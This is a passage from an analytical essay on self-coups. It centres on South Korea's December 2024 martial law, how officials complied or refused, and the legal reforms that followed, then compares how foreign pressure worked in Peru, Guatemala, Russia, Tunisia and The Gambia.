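Ryu Hyuk, the justice ministry's inspector general, gave the clearest refusal of the night. He went to a meeting of senior staff called by the justice minister, Park Sung-jae, learned that it was about martial law, and told Park he would not carry out any order connected with it. He resigned before midnight. In an interview reported in Asia Business Daily's *'Anti-Martial Law Resignation' Ryu Hyuk*, he said that an official who did routine work under an illegal order could end up like a guard at Auschwitz, and that everyone involved should be punished according to their part in it. He had sided with Yoon in 2020, when he objected to an earlier justice minister's suspension of Yoon, who was then prosecutor general.

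Park, the minister, stayed, and South Korean courts later convicted him of taking part in the insurrection. According to ABC Color, the appeals court cleared him of charges related to travel bans and to his asking whether the prisons had room for politicians.

Other officials neither refused nor obeyed. Under an old military contingency plan, the foreign minister, Cho, would have sent embassies material justifying martial law. He held an emergency staff meeting but gave no such instruction. The interior minister, Lee, was convicted of passing on orders to cut off water and electricity to critical news organisations. The head of the fire service, Heo Seok-gon, told parliament that Lee had asked him to cooperate if the police made such a request. Asia Business Daily's *Fire Commissioner* quotes Heo as saying that this was "not a clear order", and reports that he took no action because cutting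 off utilities was not a job for firefighters. AM 920 The Answer's *South Korea's former interior minister gets 7-year sentence for aiding martial law* gives a simpler reason, that martial law ended too soon. Both reasons could be true. Officials who wait for a clearer order, or for another agency to ask, may never have to refuse.

Yoon telephoned the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times. Cho ordered a complete blockade of the National Assembly, which kept some members out and made others climb the wall. But Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, reports that Cho did not cooperate with orders to arrest lawmakers or to locate the politicians, journalists and judges on a list.

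Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, testified that Yoon called him and told him to round up the lawmakers. When a military commander read him the names, he stopped writing them down about halfway through, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Key Witnesses, Including Hong, Face President Yoon at the Constitutional Court*. Yoon said he had called only to encourage him. Herald Business' *First probe of former Joint Chiefs chairman since arrest warrant rejected* reports that Hong has since come under investigation and denies wrongdoing, so he has an interest in how people remember that night. But the Constitutional Court found that Yoon had asked Hong to support the commander whose unit was to track down 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and party leaders.

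Won presents the people who held back as hidden heroes, but the government's review, published in February 2026, was much harsher. Asia Business Daily's *Constitution-Respecting TF Requests Investigation of 110 Incumbent Public Officials* (2026) reports that the review sought disciplinary action against 89 people and concluded that senior officials had mostly either carried out illegal orders or stood by. Of the 110 people referred for investigation, 108 were from the military. The other two worked at the foreign ministry, although their minister had opposed Yoon to his face. Yoon's successor government ran the review, and some people were referred only because they would not give statements, so the 110 are not all proven accomplices. Even so, the findings make it hard to argue that the civil service as a whole resisted.

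### A chain of ten officials

Self-coups look much harder than they are if each official is assumed to decide independently whether to comply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a self-coup needs ten officials and that each complies with probability 0.8. The chance that all ten comply is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. If each complies with probability 0.95, the chance is about 60%. Self-coups by elected leaders succeed roughly four times out of five, and for all ten officials to comply that often, each would have to comply with a probability of almost 0.98.

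Leaders can improve these odds by replacing people who refuse. If each of the ten posts has one substitute who is equally likely to comply, the chance of filling them all with people who comply rises from 11% to about 66%. But replacing people takes time, and Castillo, who had reshuffled his cabinet several times in 17 months, could not do it again in two hours.

The more serious flaw is the assumption that each official decides independently. Suppose instead that the officials decide one after another. The first complies with probability 0.8. Each later official complies with probability 0.98 if the previous one complied and 0.08 if the previous one refused. Each official is still 80% likely to comply overall, but the results for the group are very different.

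| How the officials decide | All ten comply | All ten refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, each with probability 0.8 | 11% | About 1 in 10 million |
| Alone, each with probability 0.95 | 60% | Practically never |
| Watching the previous official, 0.8 on average | 67% | 9% |

When officials watch one another, they all act the same way about three-quarters of the time. The leader is six times as likely to get everyone's help as when they don't watch one another, but there is also a real risk that they will all desert him.

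Han's testimony is direct evidence of this kind of watching. He says he left it to Choi and Cho to object, and the silent ministers around him could easily have taken the prime minister's silence as consent. Choi and Cho objected in a closed room with no minutes, so police officers and civil servants outside could not follow their example. In Lima, ministers resigned publicly, one after another, and anyone with a phone could see them leaving the government.

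The Peruvian resignations do not prove that ministers were imitating one another, however. All of them had just watched the same broadcast by a president with few visible allies, and they could have reached the same conclusion separately. The difference matters for safeguards, because publicising the first refusal helps only if other officials are likely to follow it.

### Cause or symptom

Refusals that come after a self-coup has clearly failed do little to explain why it failed. South Korea's entire cabinet offered to resign on 4 December, according to NK News' *ROK officials for North Korea policy resign en masse* (2024), but by then the Assembly had voted and Yoon had backed down. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, said he had argued for lifting martial law at the cabinet's second meeting, but officials had contacted him at about 2:30 a.m., almost an hour and a half after the Assembly's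 vote. Chávez's resignation in Peru, during the roll call, is a similar case.

Earlier refusals are better evidence. Salas objected before Castillo had said anything in public, and Ryu resigned more than an hour before the Assembly voted, so neither could have been reacting to the outcome. They may still have expected the leader to lose, which would have been good reason to get out early. But Ryu also said that those responsible must answer for it however long it took, which doesn't sound like a calculation about that night.

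Even a sincere early refusal may have no effect. Ryu's resignation did not stop his minister, and nothing suggests that it changed what happened at the Assembly. The civilian refusals most likely to have mattered in Seoul were those of the police chief and Hong, because they left politicians on the list free to organise the vote. But these refusals may not have been decisive, since soldiers also had orders to find those politicians and arrested nobody. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the military and police performing their duties passively, not to the cabinet.

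Ministers probably mattered more in Peru. AS/COA's *Primer* (2022) attributes Castillo's failure to the speed with which ministers, diplomats and the army chief abandoned him. Legislators who had been ready to keep him could see from these departures that he was finished, and commanders could see that they would be serving a president without a government. But his ministers could not have kept Congress open by themselves. If the police had locked the building, Castillo would have had to replace some ministers, but nobody would have been in a position to remove him. Fujimori had secured his commanders before he acted, while Castillo apparently had the support of two retired officers whom he had recently put in charge of defence and intelligence.

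Castillo's ministers most likely hastened a failure that the police and armed forces made certain. In South Korea, the ministers' objections could have mattered more if anyone outside the meeting had needed their consent. Yoon had none of the required signatures, but police commanders sealed off the Assembly without having to see any.

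## South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law shortly before 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. None of his ministers had stopped him, and police commanders had already prepared riot units to deploy at the National Assembly. Two and a half hours later, with soldiers inside the building, 190 of the Assembly's 300 members voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30 a.m.

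### Before the declaration

Yoon won the presidency in 2022 by about 247,000 votes, and his People Power Party (PPP) never had a majority in the Assembly. The opposition won the April 2024 election by a landslide. Its main party, the Democratic Party, held 170 seats, according to Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* (2025). The opposition could pass bills but lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override his vetoes. By December it had proposed 22 impeachment motions against his officials and cut his 2025 budget in committee. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* (2024) reports that his approval rating had not risen above 30% since March.

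Yoon gave key posts in the army, police, prosecution and intelligence service to men from his old high school, according to GIGA. He also reversed security reforms that his predecessor had made in response to a 2017 martial law plan. President Park Geun-hye's defence minister had ordered that plan while the Constitutional Court was deciding whether to remove her, in case she stayed in office and people protested. It included ways to keep the Assembly from gathering enough members to end martial law.

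GIGA dates the plans for Yoon's martial law to March 2024 and describes secret meetings that year between his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, and commanders of the units that later deployed. Yoon sometimes attended. The Seoul Central District Court, which in February 2026 convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection, found that he decided only on 1 December to take control of the Assembly, by force if necessary, according to the summary of its judgment in The Asia Business Daily's *Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason*. Prosecutors had argued that he spent about a year preparing a long dictatorship. The judges answered that the prosecutors' main document, a retired general's notebook, was undated, that Yoon's remarks over meals could have been mere complaints, and that the measures were "too crude and poorly prepared" to have been planned for long.

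A ruling in another case suggests that the 1 December date may be too late. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut Yoon's sentence over drone flights to Pyongyang in October 2024. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), prosecutors said that he had wanted to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. Both courts could be right, because Yoon could have looked for a pretext before deciding to send soldiers into parliament. Most likely, he and a few officers discussed martial law for months but worked out what the troops would do only in the last days. The appeal ruling in the insurrection case, due on 26 January 2027, may change this account.

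### The power to end martial law

The Assembly can end martial law under Article 77 with 151 votes, without the agreement of any court or minister. Park Chung-hee avoided a similar rule in 1972 by dissolving the Assembly.

In an interview with reporters in February 2026, the Assembly's speaker, Woo Won-shik, described a weakness in the rule. The constitution lets the Assembly end martial law but does not require its approval beforehand, so a president can succeed by stopping it from meeting. Woo said this weakness led to the idea of arresting the speaker and besieging the Assembly building (Lee, 2026, *Assembly speaker vows to reform 'outdated' Constitution with local election referendum*).

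### The night

Published times for the declaration range from 10:23 to 10:30 p.m., perhaps because some sources give the start of Yoon's speech and others the declaration itself. He left the cabinet room at about 10:18. The later times in this table come mainly from The Korea Times' *Timeline*, *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024), and a helicopter radio log that Kang and Kim (2026) obtained for *On the day martial law was declared*.

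| Time | Troops, police and government | Lawmakers, staff and citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10:30 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television | The speaker calls all members to the chamber |
| By 11:00 | Police restrict entry to the Assembly; troops and police take control of entrances at the election commission | Crowds begin to gather |
| 10:59–11:11 | Helicopters wait for permission to enter Seoul's airspace | Members travel to the Assembly |
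| 11:28 | The army announces a decree banning political activity | Members climb fences to get in |
| 11:48 | Soldiers try to force their way in | Citizens and aides resist |
| 12:24 a.m. | Soldiers break a window and enter the main building | Staff pile furniture in the corridors |
| 1:02 | Soldiers are still outside the chamber | Members vote 190–0 to end martial law |
| 1:14 | A second helicopter load of soldiers lands | The vote is already over |
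| 4:27 | Yoon accepts the vote | – |

In his speech Yoon blamed "anti-state forces" and North Korean communists. The army chief, General Park An-su, became martial law commander and issued Proclamation No. 1, which banned all activity by the Assembly, local councils and political parties. It also placed the media under military control, banned strikes and gave striking doctors 48 hours to return to work. Soldiers and police could arrest violators without a warrant, according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*. The proclamation took effect at 11 p.m., almost half an hour before the army announced it.

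The police closed the Assembly's gates, relaxed the restrictions for a while and then imposed a complete blockade. The police officer who headed the Assembly's security guards helped to keep members out, though the district court found that he also quietly let some in. Speaker Woo, 67, climbed a fence to get in.

Lee Jae-myung, the Democratic Party's leader, livestreamed his journey to the Assembly for nearly 23 minutes. From his car he asked people to come and help members get inside, and warned that the army would probably try to arrest them. The video ended with him climbing a fence. Hundreds of people went to the Assembly, and some surrounded an armoured vehicle until police cleared a way for it. By about 1 a.m. the crowd at the main gate had grown to roughly 2,000.

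Rising and Kim report that more than 150 members had reached the Assembly by midnight, but that many were struggling to get into the chamber. Diritti Comparati reports only 60 inside the building at that time. Both figures could be right if most of the others were still at the gates or on the grounds.

The district court found that special forces soldiers inside the building had orders to remove the people already there and keep everyone else out. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon told the special forces commander and others that there did not seem to be enough members for a vote yet, and that they should "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people in there" (*The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*). Kim Hyun-tae, the colonel who led the troops into the building, said that senior commanders had ordered him to prevent more than 150 members, a majority of the Assembly, from gathering,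 according to Human Rights Watch. Yoon has denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers.

### The arrest list and the election commission

The Defence Counterintelligence Command was told to track down 14 people, whose names the defence minister read to its head, Yeo In-hyung. The Constitutional Court found that the command was to arrest them "if necessary", but the district court concluded that all 14 were to be arrested. The district court also found that the teams sent out understood that they were to begin by detaining Woo, Lee and Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party.

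The list also included people outside parliament, among them a former chief justice and another retired Supreme Court justice. The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, remembered 15 names instead of 14. He testified that Yoon had also told him, a few hours before the declaration, to occupy the newsrooms of several media organisations, including the broadcaster MBC.

More soldiers went to three National Election Commission buildings than to the Assembly, as *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* points out. Without a warrant, they restricted access, took five officials' phones and filmed the computer systems. Yoon wanted proof that earlier elections had been fraudulent, a claim that had circulated on the far right since 2020. The district court found that he had agreed to a plan to seize and analyse the commission's servers and interrogate its staff. The Constitutional Court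 noted that the commission had already fixed most of its security weaknesses before the April 2024 election.

GIGA reports that the troops secured the commission's buildings. The army therefore succeeded at one target and failed at the other while acting for the same president on the same night.

### Why the Assembly was able to vote

At the election commission there was no large crowd and nobody was trying to vote, so soldiers could follow their orders without hurting anyone. At the Assembly they would have had to force their way through aides, citizens and furniture to reach elected politicians. Accounts differ on who deserves the credit for stopping Yoon. GIGA credits the opposition parties and civil society, whereas *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* says the military's self-restraint seems to be the only thing that stopped him. The Constitutional Court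 credited both, and the comparison between the two sites supports the court, because reluctance to use violence slows soldiers down only when people are in their way.

The soldiers were reluctant to remove lawmakers. Kim Hyeong-gi, a special forces battalion commander, testified in April 2025 that his men had opposed the order to do so, according to KBS World's *Mantan Presiden Yoon Sangkal Tuduhan Pemberontakan di Sidang Pengadilan ke-2*. He had a reason to stress their resistance, since he also asked the court not to treat them as rebels. But the soldiers were inside the building for 38 minutes before the vote, and a unit determined to reach the chamber would probably have done so.

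Some of the troops' restraint was due to Yoon. The district court accepted that he had ordered them not to carry live ammunition, and counted this in his favour when sentencing him. But he also ordered soldiers to break down doors, which left them to decide how much force he wanted. Cameras filmed Ahn Gwi-ryeong, a Democratic Party spokesperson, pulling at a soldier's rifle and shouting at him. Rising and Kim describe the rifle as loaded, which is hard to reconcile with the court's finding.

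The troops also arrived late, partly because of secrecy. The district court found that Kim Yong-hyun had not told commanders such as Yeo the whole plan, because he was worried about security and resistance. He hinted at their missions instead. The commanders guessed what he meant, felt they had to oby, and half hoped that nothing would come of it. According to Kang and Kim, the Capital Defence Command held the helicopters outside Seoul for 12 minutes because they had no clearance, and one crew had forgotten its flight log. When helicopters returned to the special forces base for more soldiers, those soldiers were slow to board. They landed at the Assembly 12 minutes after the vote and left within about three minutes.

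It is hard to know whether the result would have changed if the first soldiers had arrived 12 minutes sooner. Fewer members would have been inside, but 190 voted when 151 were enough, so Yoon's forces would have had to keep out at least 40 more. The second helicopter load could have mattered more if the Assembly had taken longer to vote, but the motion went to a vote about two minutes after members introduced it.

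Yoon's party, the PPP, was split, but the Assembly did not need the dissenters' votes. Eighteen of the 190 members who voted belonged to the PPP, and without them the motion would still have had 172 votes, 21 more than the minimum. The split probably mattered more as a signal to the army, because Han Dong-hoon publicly called the declaration unlawful and unconstitutional while soldiers were still on their way to the Assembly or at its doors.

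South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of the National Assembly demands it, so the 190 votes to lift it gave soldiers a legal order they could obey by leaving. They had left one of the Assembly's gates by 1:12 a.m., ten minutes after the result.

The rule was less effective with Yoon, who took almost three and a half hours to announce that he accepted the vote. The district court found that Kim Yong-hyun and the retired general Noh Sang-won discussed the situation after the vote and looked for countermeasures. Article 77 requires the president to comply but does not end martial law automatically, so there was time to look for a way round it.

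### Would a better-prepared attempt have worked?

GIGA suggests that a less amateurish attempt might have allowed Yoon to set up an elected dictatorship. The first part of that claim, that a more competent attempt might have succeeded, is plausible. The Assembly was able to vote because police let some members through, troops arrived late and soldiers held back, none of which was guaranteed.

But better preparation would also have increased the risk of a leak. The plan was crude partly because few people knew about it. Telling more commanders earlier would have given each of them time to ask a lawyer, warn a politician or consult colleagues. Kim Min-seok, a Democratic Party lawmaker, had already warned in August that martial law was coming, and most people dismissed this as party politics. A leak would have made his warning credible. Even a more careful president could therefore not easily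 have avoided the errors made that night.

GIGA's further claim, that Yoon could have gone on to rule as a dictator, depends on more than a blocked vote. By the test this reference uses, the Assembly would have had to stay closed for a month. The district court thought Yoon wanted to paralyse it "for a considerable period of time", because the decree banned its work outright and nobody had planned when to withdraw the troops. Diritti Comparati mentions a note about a budget for an emergency legislative body, which suggests that somebody had considered replacing the Assembly.

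Yoon could plausibly have stopped the vote, but he probably could not have kept the Assembly shut for a month without a level of violence that he had told his troops to avoid. His party's leader opposed him, a poll released ten days later put disapproval at 85%, and his soldiers had been unwilling to hurt civilians even on the first night. Still, *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* is too confident in saying there is "no doubt" that protesters would have forced an end to martial law within days or weeks. In May 1980 the army crushed protests against martial law in the city of Gwangju, and the general behind the crackdown, Chun Doo-hwan, ruled for most of the decade, though his position was much stronger than Yoon's.

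### Impeachment, arrest and removal

Six opposition parties filed a motion to impeach Yoon on the afternoon of 4 December. Impeachment needed 200 votes, and they held 192 seats. On 7 December, with about 100,000 protesters outside, almost every PPP member walked out before the vote. Only three PPP members took part, so 195 votes were cast and the motion failed.

Eighteen PPP members had voted to end martial law, but only three were willing to vote on removing Yoon. A leader's own party can more easily support ending an emergency, because it loses nothing once the leader gives in, whereas removing Yoon could hand the presidency to Lee Jae-myung. The PPP's leader and the prime minister instead proposed that Yoon stay out of state affairs and resign in an "early and orderly" way. The opposition called this unconstitutional, because no law lets a party leader and a prime minister share out a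 sitting president's powers.

That compromise became harder to defend over the following week. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, told lawmakers about the order to drag members out, and Colonel Kim gave his account publicly. On 12 December Yoon called martial law a legitimate "act of governance" and described the Assembly as a monster. Two days later the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85, with three abstentions and eight invalid ballots. At least 12 PPP members must have voted to impeach. The vote immediately suspended his powers.

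The case then went to the Constitutional Court, where removing Yoon required six votes. Only six of the court's nine seats were filled, so a single dissent could have kept him in office. The Assembly approved three more judges on 26 December, but the acting president, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint them, and the Assembly impeached him too. His replacement appointed two, which brought the court to eight.

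Yoon meanwhile ignored three summonses from the agency investigating him for insurrection. A court issued a warrant for his arrest on 31 December, but hundreds of Presidential Security Service agents guarded his residence and turned the investigators away. Police and investigators took him into custody only on 15 January 2025, making him the first sitting South Korean president to be arrested. Four days later, when a judge extended his detention, some of his supporters stormed the courthouse and searched for the judge inside. A court ruling freed him on 8 March, and he waited for the verdict at home.

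An appeals court later said that Yoon had treated security service staff as his private forces (Song 2026, *Appeals court sentences Yoon to seven years*). The standoff shows a limit to what the Assembly had achieved, because some armed officials still obeyed Yoon six weeks after the army returned to barracks and a month after he lost his powers. They could protect him from arrest, but they could not have restarted the attack on parliament.

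On 4 April 2025 the eight judges unanimously removed Yoon from office. The judge Eungi Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, notes that they took 111 days, compared with 63 and 91 in the two earlier presidential cases, and had to finish before two of them retired on 18 April. Yoon's main defence was that he had meant martial law only as a warning to the public about the opposition's behaviour, and that it had been too short to do harm. The judges answered that the law does not allow martial law as a warning, and that he had in any case sent troops to obstruct the Assembly. The second helicopter load is further evidence against this defence, since a warning would not have needed reinforcements.

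The judges also rejected his claim of a national crisis. When he declared martial law, only two impeachment trials were in progress, the laws he objected to had not taken effect, and the Assembly had not yet voted on the budget. But they also criticised the opposition, writing that its use of impeachment raised concerns and that the Assembly should have respected minority opinion and sought compromise. Yoon still maintains that he only meant to warn the opposition, and said so again in his final statement to the appeals court in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

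### Changes to the martial law rules

The Assembly amended the Martial Law Act on 3 July 2025, a month after Lee Jae-myung became president, and he promulgated the amendment on 22 July. Soldiers and police may no longer enter the Assembly without the speaker's approval, and nobody may obstruct its members, according to International IDEA's *Republic of Korea* (2025). Yoon's troops were already acting unconstitutionally, so the new law mostly makes such violations easier to recognise, because an officer ordered to the Assembly can now simply check whether the speaker has approved.

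The law protects the Assembly only if officers and police obey it. Woo has therefore argued that the Assembly should have its own independent guards. On the night of 3 December, the Assembly's security chief took orders from the Seoul police.

Changing Article 77 itself has proved much harder. In March 2026 six parties agreed on a draft constitutional amendment under which martial law would lapse if the Assembly rejected it or failed to approve it within 48 hours. The amendment needed 197 votes, but Cho (2026), in *Six parties push amendment plan despite PPP opposition*, counted at most 187 without the PPP. The speaker dropped the vote on 8 May after the PPP began a filibuster, according to The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law*.

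At present, martial law continues if lawmakers can't meet, so a president gains by keeping them out. Under the draft amendment, it would lapse after 48 hours unless they met and approved it. A president prepared to surround parliament might ignore the deadline too, but every officer would then know that the president's orders had no legal basis, even if no lawmaker had reached the chamber.

In November 2026 a new speaker, Cho Jeong-sik, said the Assembly would lead another attempt to revise the constitution. He ruled out any change that would let Lee serve a second consecutive term (Park, 2026, *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says*). Any amendment will still need PPP votes, unless the party loses seats first.

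## Pressure from abroad

South Korea's lawmakers ended martial law in 2024 before foreign governments could do much about it. Outsiders have usually had weeks or years to respond to a self-coup, with mixed results. They helped to reverse seizures of power in Guatemala and The Gambia, where the leader's own officials were already deserting him or unwilling to fight. In Peru they pressed the president into holding an election, but his self-coup had already succeeded. In the Philippines and Russia the main Western powers sided with the president.

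| Channel | Whom it moves | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Aid, loans and trade | Finance ministers, exporters, banks | Days for a threat, months for a shortage of money |
| Recognition | Embassies and holders of state assets abroad | Hours, but with little effect on officials at home |
| Regional bodies' rules | The leader and his diplomats | Days to meet, weeks to agree |
| Military aid and training | Senior officers | Months or years |
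| Private warnings | Commanders who have not yet chosen a side | Immediately, even before an attempt |

### Peru and Guatemala

In June 1991 the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted Resolution 1080. If a member's democratic institutions suffered a "sudden or irregular interruption", the secretary general had to call a meeting of the OAS's permanent council, and foreign ministers or the General Assembly had to meet within ten days. The wording covered self-coups as well as ordinary coups, but the resolution only required governments to meet and let them decide how to respond.

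The foreign ministers of the Organization of American States met on 13 April 1992, eight days after Fujimori closed Peru's Congress. They condemned the closure and sent a mission to Lima, but imposed no sanctions. The United States suspended most of its aid, and lenders delayed loans. Peru was vulnerable to this pressure because Fujimori had spent almost two years repairing its relations with foreign creditors.

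The pressure also reached Fujimori through his own government. Cameron and Jaramillo (2022), in *Challenges to Democracy in the Andes*, write that some cabinet members resisted the self-coup and that several of these had influence with creditors. On 18 May, at an OAS meeting in the Bahamas, Fujimori promised to hold elections for a constituent congress.

By then Congress had been closed for six weeks. Foreign governments had given Fujimori a reason to hold an election, but he set the rules, and he had little to fear from voters because about 80% of Peruvians approved of the closure. The new legislature was also much weaker. Cameron found that most bills now came from the executive, and that by early 1998 the Congress elected in 1995 had not investigated any wrongdoing by the government or the army. The OAS had closed its case soon after the 1992 vote, giving up its leverage before anyone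 could see how the new Congress would behave.

Foreign pressure worked faster in Guatemala. Within days of Serrano's self-coup in May 1993, the United States suspended aid and warned that Guatemala could lose its preferential access to the American market. Losing that access would have hurt exporters directly, and they could press Serrano and the army before the treasury ran short. The OAS secretary general arrived four days after the self-coup for talks with both sides. Serrano left office on 1 June, two days before the foreign ministers met under Resolution 1080.

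Serrano was also losing at home, where the Constitutional Court had ruled against him and the army was divided. The trade threat probably hastened his fall by turning business leaders against him, but it is hard to say whether he would have fallen without it. Peru's exporters also had reason to worry in 1992, but Fujimori's commanders had already taken his side, and no court was left to give them a reason to abandon him.

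### When foreign governments side with the leader

When Marcos imposed martial law in 1972, the United States was still fighting in Vietnam and relied on two bases in the Philippines, Clark Air Base and the naval base at Subic Bay. The Nixon administration did not condemn him, and American military aid increased. The American Chamber of Commerce in the Philippines sent him a telegram wishing him success. Washington turned against Marcos only in the mid-1980s, when it pressed him to hold an early election. In February 1986, more than 13 years after the Philippine Congress had closed, part of his army revolted and a US senator close to President Reagan advised him by telephone to leave.

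Park Chung-hee's government told the US embassy about its plans a day before he dissolved South Korea's National Assembly in October 1972. The United States, which had tens of thousands of troops in the country, distanced itself from the decision but made no serious attempt to stop it.

In Russia, Western support came within hours. President Clinton telephoned Yeltsin on 21 September 1993, the day of Yeltsin's decree, and then backed him in public, as did other Western governments. A month later in Moscow, Clinton's secretary of state, Warren Christopher, said that the United States did not easily support the suspension of parliaments, but that these were extraordinary times.

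Clinton's government had punished Serrano less than four months before it backed Yeltsin. Russia had nuclear weapons, and Western leaders thought that Yeltsin was the best hope for economic reform and that a parliament elected under Soviet rule was an obstacle to it. The United States had no comparable interests at stake in Guatemala, so it risked little by punishing Serrano. Yeltsin's promise of elections does not explain the difference, because Serrano had called elections too.

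However, Western support did not win over the Russian army, which declared itself neutral the day after Clinton's call. The support mattered more afterwards, because Yeltsin never had to choose between keeping his new constitution and Western loans.

### Tunisia: aid, loans and migration

Tunisia depended heavily on foreign lenders when Saied froze parliament in July 2021, and the United States was an important supplier to its army. In *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, Grewal writes that Washington cut military aid gradually and only by half, which was not enough to change the calculations of Saied or his officers. The State Department also certified to Congress that Tunisia's army was still apolitical and professional, although soldiers had closed the parliament. Officers could reasonably have concluded that the United States did not think they had done wrong.

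Diplomats had slightly more effect. On 10 December 2021 the ambassadors of the G7 countries and the EU called for a timetable for Tunisia's return to democratic institutions. Three days later Saied announced one, with a constitutional referendum in July 2022 and parliamentary elections that December, though he may have been planning to do so anyway. He kept to the dates, but he wrote the constitution himself, and only about 11% of voters took part in the first round of the parliamentary elections.

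The dispute between Saied and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was about economics, though the IMF is sometimes counted as a source of pressure on him. In October 2022 its staff agreed to a loan of about $1.9 billion. The deal stalled because Saied would not accept conditions such as cuts to subsidies, which he called foreign "diktats". The IMF was not asking him to reopen parliament, so he could not have got the money by doing so.

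Meanwhile the EU needed Saied's help to limit migration. In 2023 Tunisia became the main departure point for migrants crossing by boat to Italy, and in July the EU signed an agreement that included €105 million for border control and migration and €150 million for Tunisia's budget. It also offered up to €900 million in loans if Tunisia reached a deal with the IMF. That month Saudi Arabia promised $500 million in loans and grants. Saied felt secure enough to return €60 million to the EU that October.

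The EU had a legal basis for acting against Saied, because its association agreement with Tunisia makes respect for democratic principles an essential element of the relationship. It could have suspended benefits under the agreement. European governments had the power to press him but decided that controlling migration mattered more.

### The gap in aid laws

Grewal points out that some donors and regional bodies have laws that suspend aid after a military coup, but that most of these do not apply to self-coups. The best-known example is Section 7008 of the annual US foreign aid act. As quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), it bars most direct aid to a government whose "duly elected head of government is deposed" by a military coup or decree, or by a coup or decree in which the military plays a decisive role.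 Aid can resume once a democratically elected government has taken office. The restriction normally doesn't apply when a president closes parliament, even if he uses soldiers, because the head of government has not been deposed.

Tunisia is a less clear case. Saied was head of state, but under the constitution the head of government was the prime minister, Hichem Mechichi. Saied dismissed him on the night the army closed parliament. This was arguably a decree deposing a head of government, with the military playing a decisive role. But Mechichi had been appointed and then confirmed by parliament, and the law does not define "duly elected". The Congressional Research Service does not list Tunisia among the countries where the restriction is in force.

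Even after an ordinary coup, the executive has a lot of freedom. The law sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup has happened, and the State Department never decided whether Egypt's 2013 military takeover was one. Exemptions cover humanitarian aid, some health programmes and some counterterrorism assistance. Since the 2023 budget year, the secretary of state has also been able to waive the restriction for individual programmes on national security grounds, and first did so in 2024, for Gabon.

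Niger shows how a self-coup can reduce the foreign penalties for a later military coup. In 2009 President Mamadou Tandja dissolved parliament and the Constitutional Court, then extended his term by referendum. The West African bloc ECOWAS suspended Niger and the EU froze aid, but Tandja stayed until the army removed him in February 2010. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States did not invoke Section 7008, which restricts aid after a military coup, and noted that Tandja had extended his rule outside the law. Washington suspended some aid but remained free to restart it. This precedent gives presidents another reason to respect term limits, while reducing the penalties generals can expect for removing one who doesn't.

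Congress has not changed the wording in the way Grewal wants. The 2026 act, which became law on 3 February, kept Section 7008, according to a summary by ONE, an anti-poverty campaign. The act also requires the State Department to notify Congress before spending certain funds in 29 countries, including Tunisia, El Salvador and Venezuela. Notification gives legislators a chance to object but doesn't stop the aid. *H.R. 8595* (2026), a bill introduced in April for the 2027 budget year, still refers only to a head of government who "is deposed".

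Grewal proposes extending the law to executive aggrandizement. The aim is sensible, but officials would then have to decide when a series of hostile laws had gone too far, and they already avoid much easier decisions. It would be more practical to start with the forcible closure of an elected legislature or a constitutional court, which happens in public on a specific date. A deadline for deciding would probably matter as much as the definition. Neither would have been enough by itself in Tunisia, where the United States and the EU could have cut far more aid than they did.

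### Does aid help or hinder a return to elections?

Using the self-coup database, Goldsmith also found that countries that received more economic aid after a self-coup tended to be less likely to hold competitive elections. Goldsmith contrasts this with ordinary coups. *Electoral Reversals*, by Goemans and Marinov (2011), and the later *Coups and Democracy* found that most successful coups since the end of the Cold War have led to competitive elections, and that the countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold them.

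The legal gap could help explain the contrast. After an ordinary coup, a donor with a law like Section 7008 may have to suspend aid until an election, so the new rulers have a financial reason to hold one. After a self-coup, the same ministries keep receiving money under the same agreements unless the donor decides to stop it. The leader can then use the aid to pay the people he depends on.

Goldsmith calls the analysis illustrative, and it does not prove that aid keeps these leaders in power. Donors may give more to leaders they need, as the United States did to Marcos, and such leaders may face less pressure to hold elections for reasons unrelated to the money. Poverty could also both attract aid and make competitive elections less likely. The database also includes dictators, many of whom ruled during the Cold War, when ordinary coups rarely led to elections either.

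Cutting aid should help if the aid itself strengthens the leader, but it may achieve little if donors merely keep paying leaders who are secure for other reasons. Comparing similar countries whose donors did and did not suspend aid would be more informative than comparing aid levels.

The kind of aid may matter too. *Protecting democracy from abroad*, a dataset covering Africa and Latin America from 1990 to 2014, accompanies a study of democracy aid, which funds things like election monitoring, courts and civic groups. The study found that democracy aid made leaders less likely to succeed in evading term limits, but had a weaker effect on whether they tried. Unlike budget support, much of this money goes to the people who might resist. Donors may prefer countries where democracy is already fairly safe, so their choices could explain some of the effect.

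### Acting before the leader has won

The Gambia is the clearest case of outsiders forcing a leader out. Yahya Jammeh lost the presidential election in December 2016, accepted the result and then rejected it a week later. ECOWAS sent presidents to negotiate and prepared a military force. The African Union said it would stop recognising Jammeh when his term ended on 19 January 2017. On that day the winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and troops led by Senegal crossed the border. The Gambian army chief had already said his men would not fight. Jammeh flew into exile two days later.

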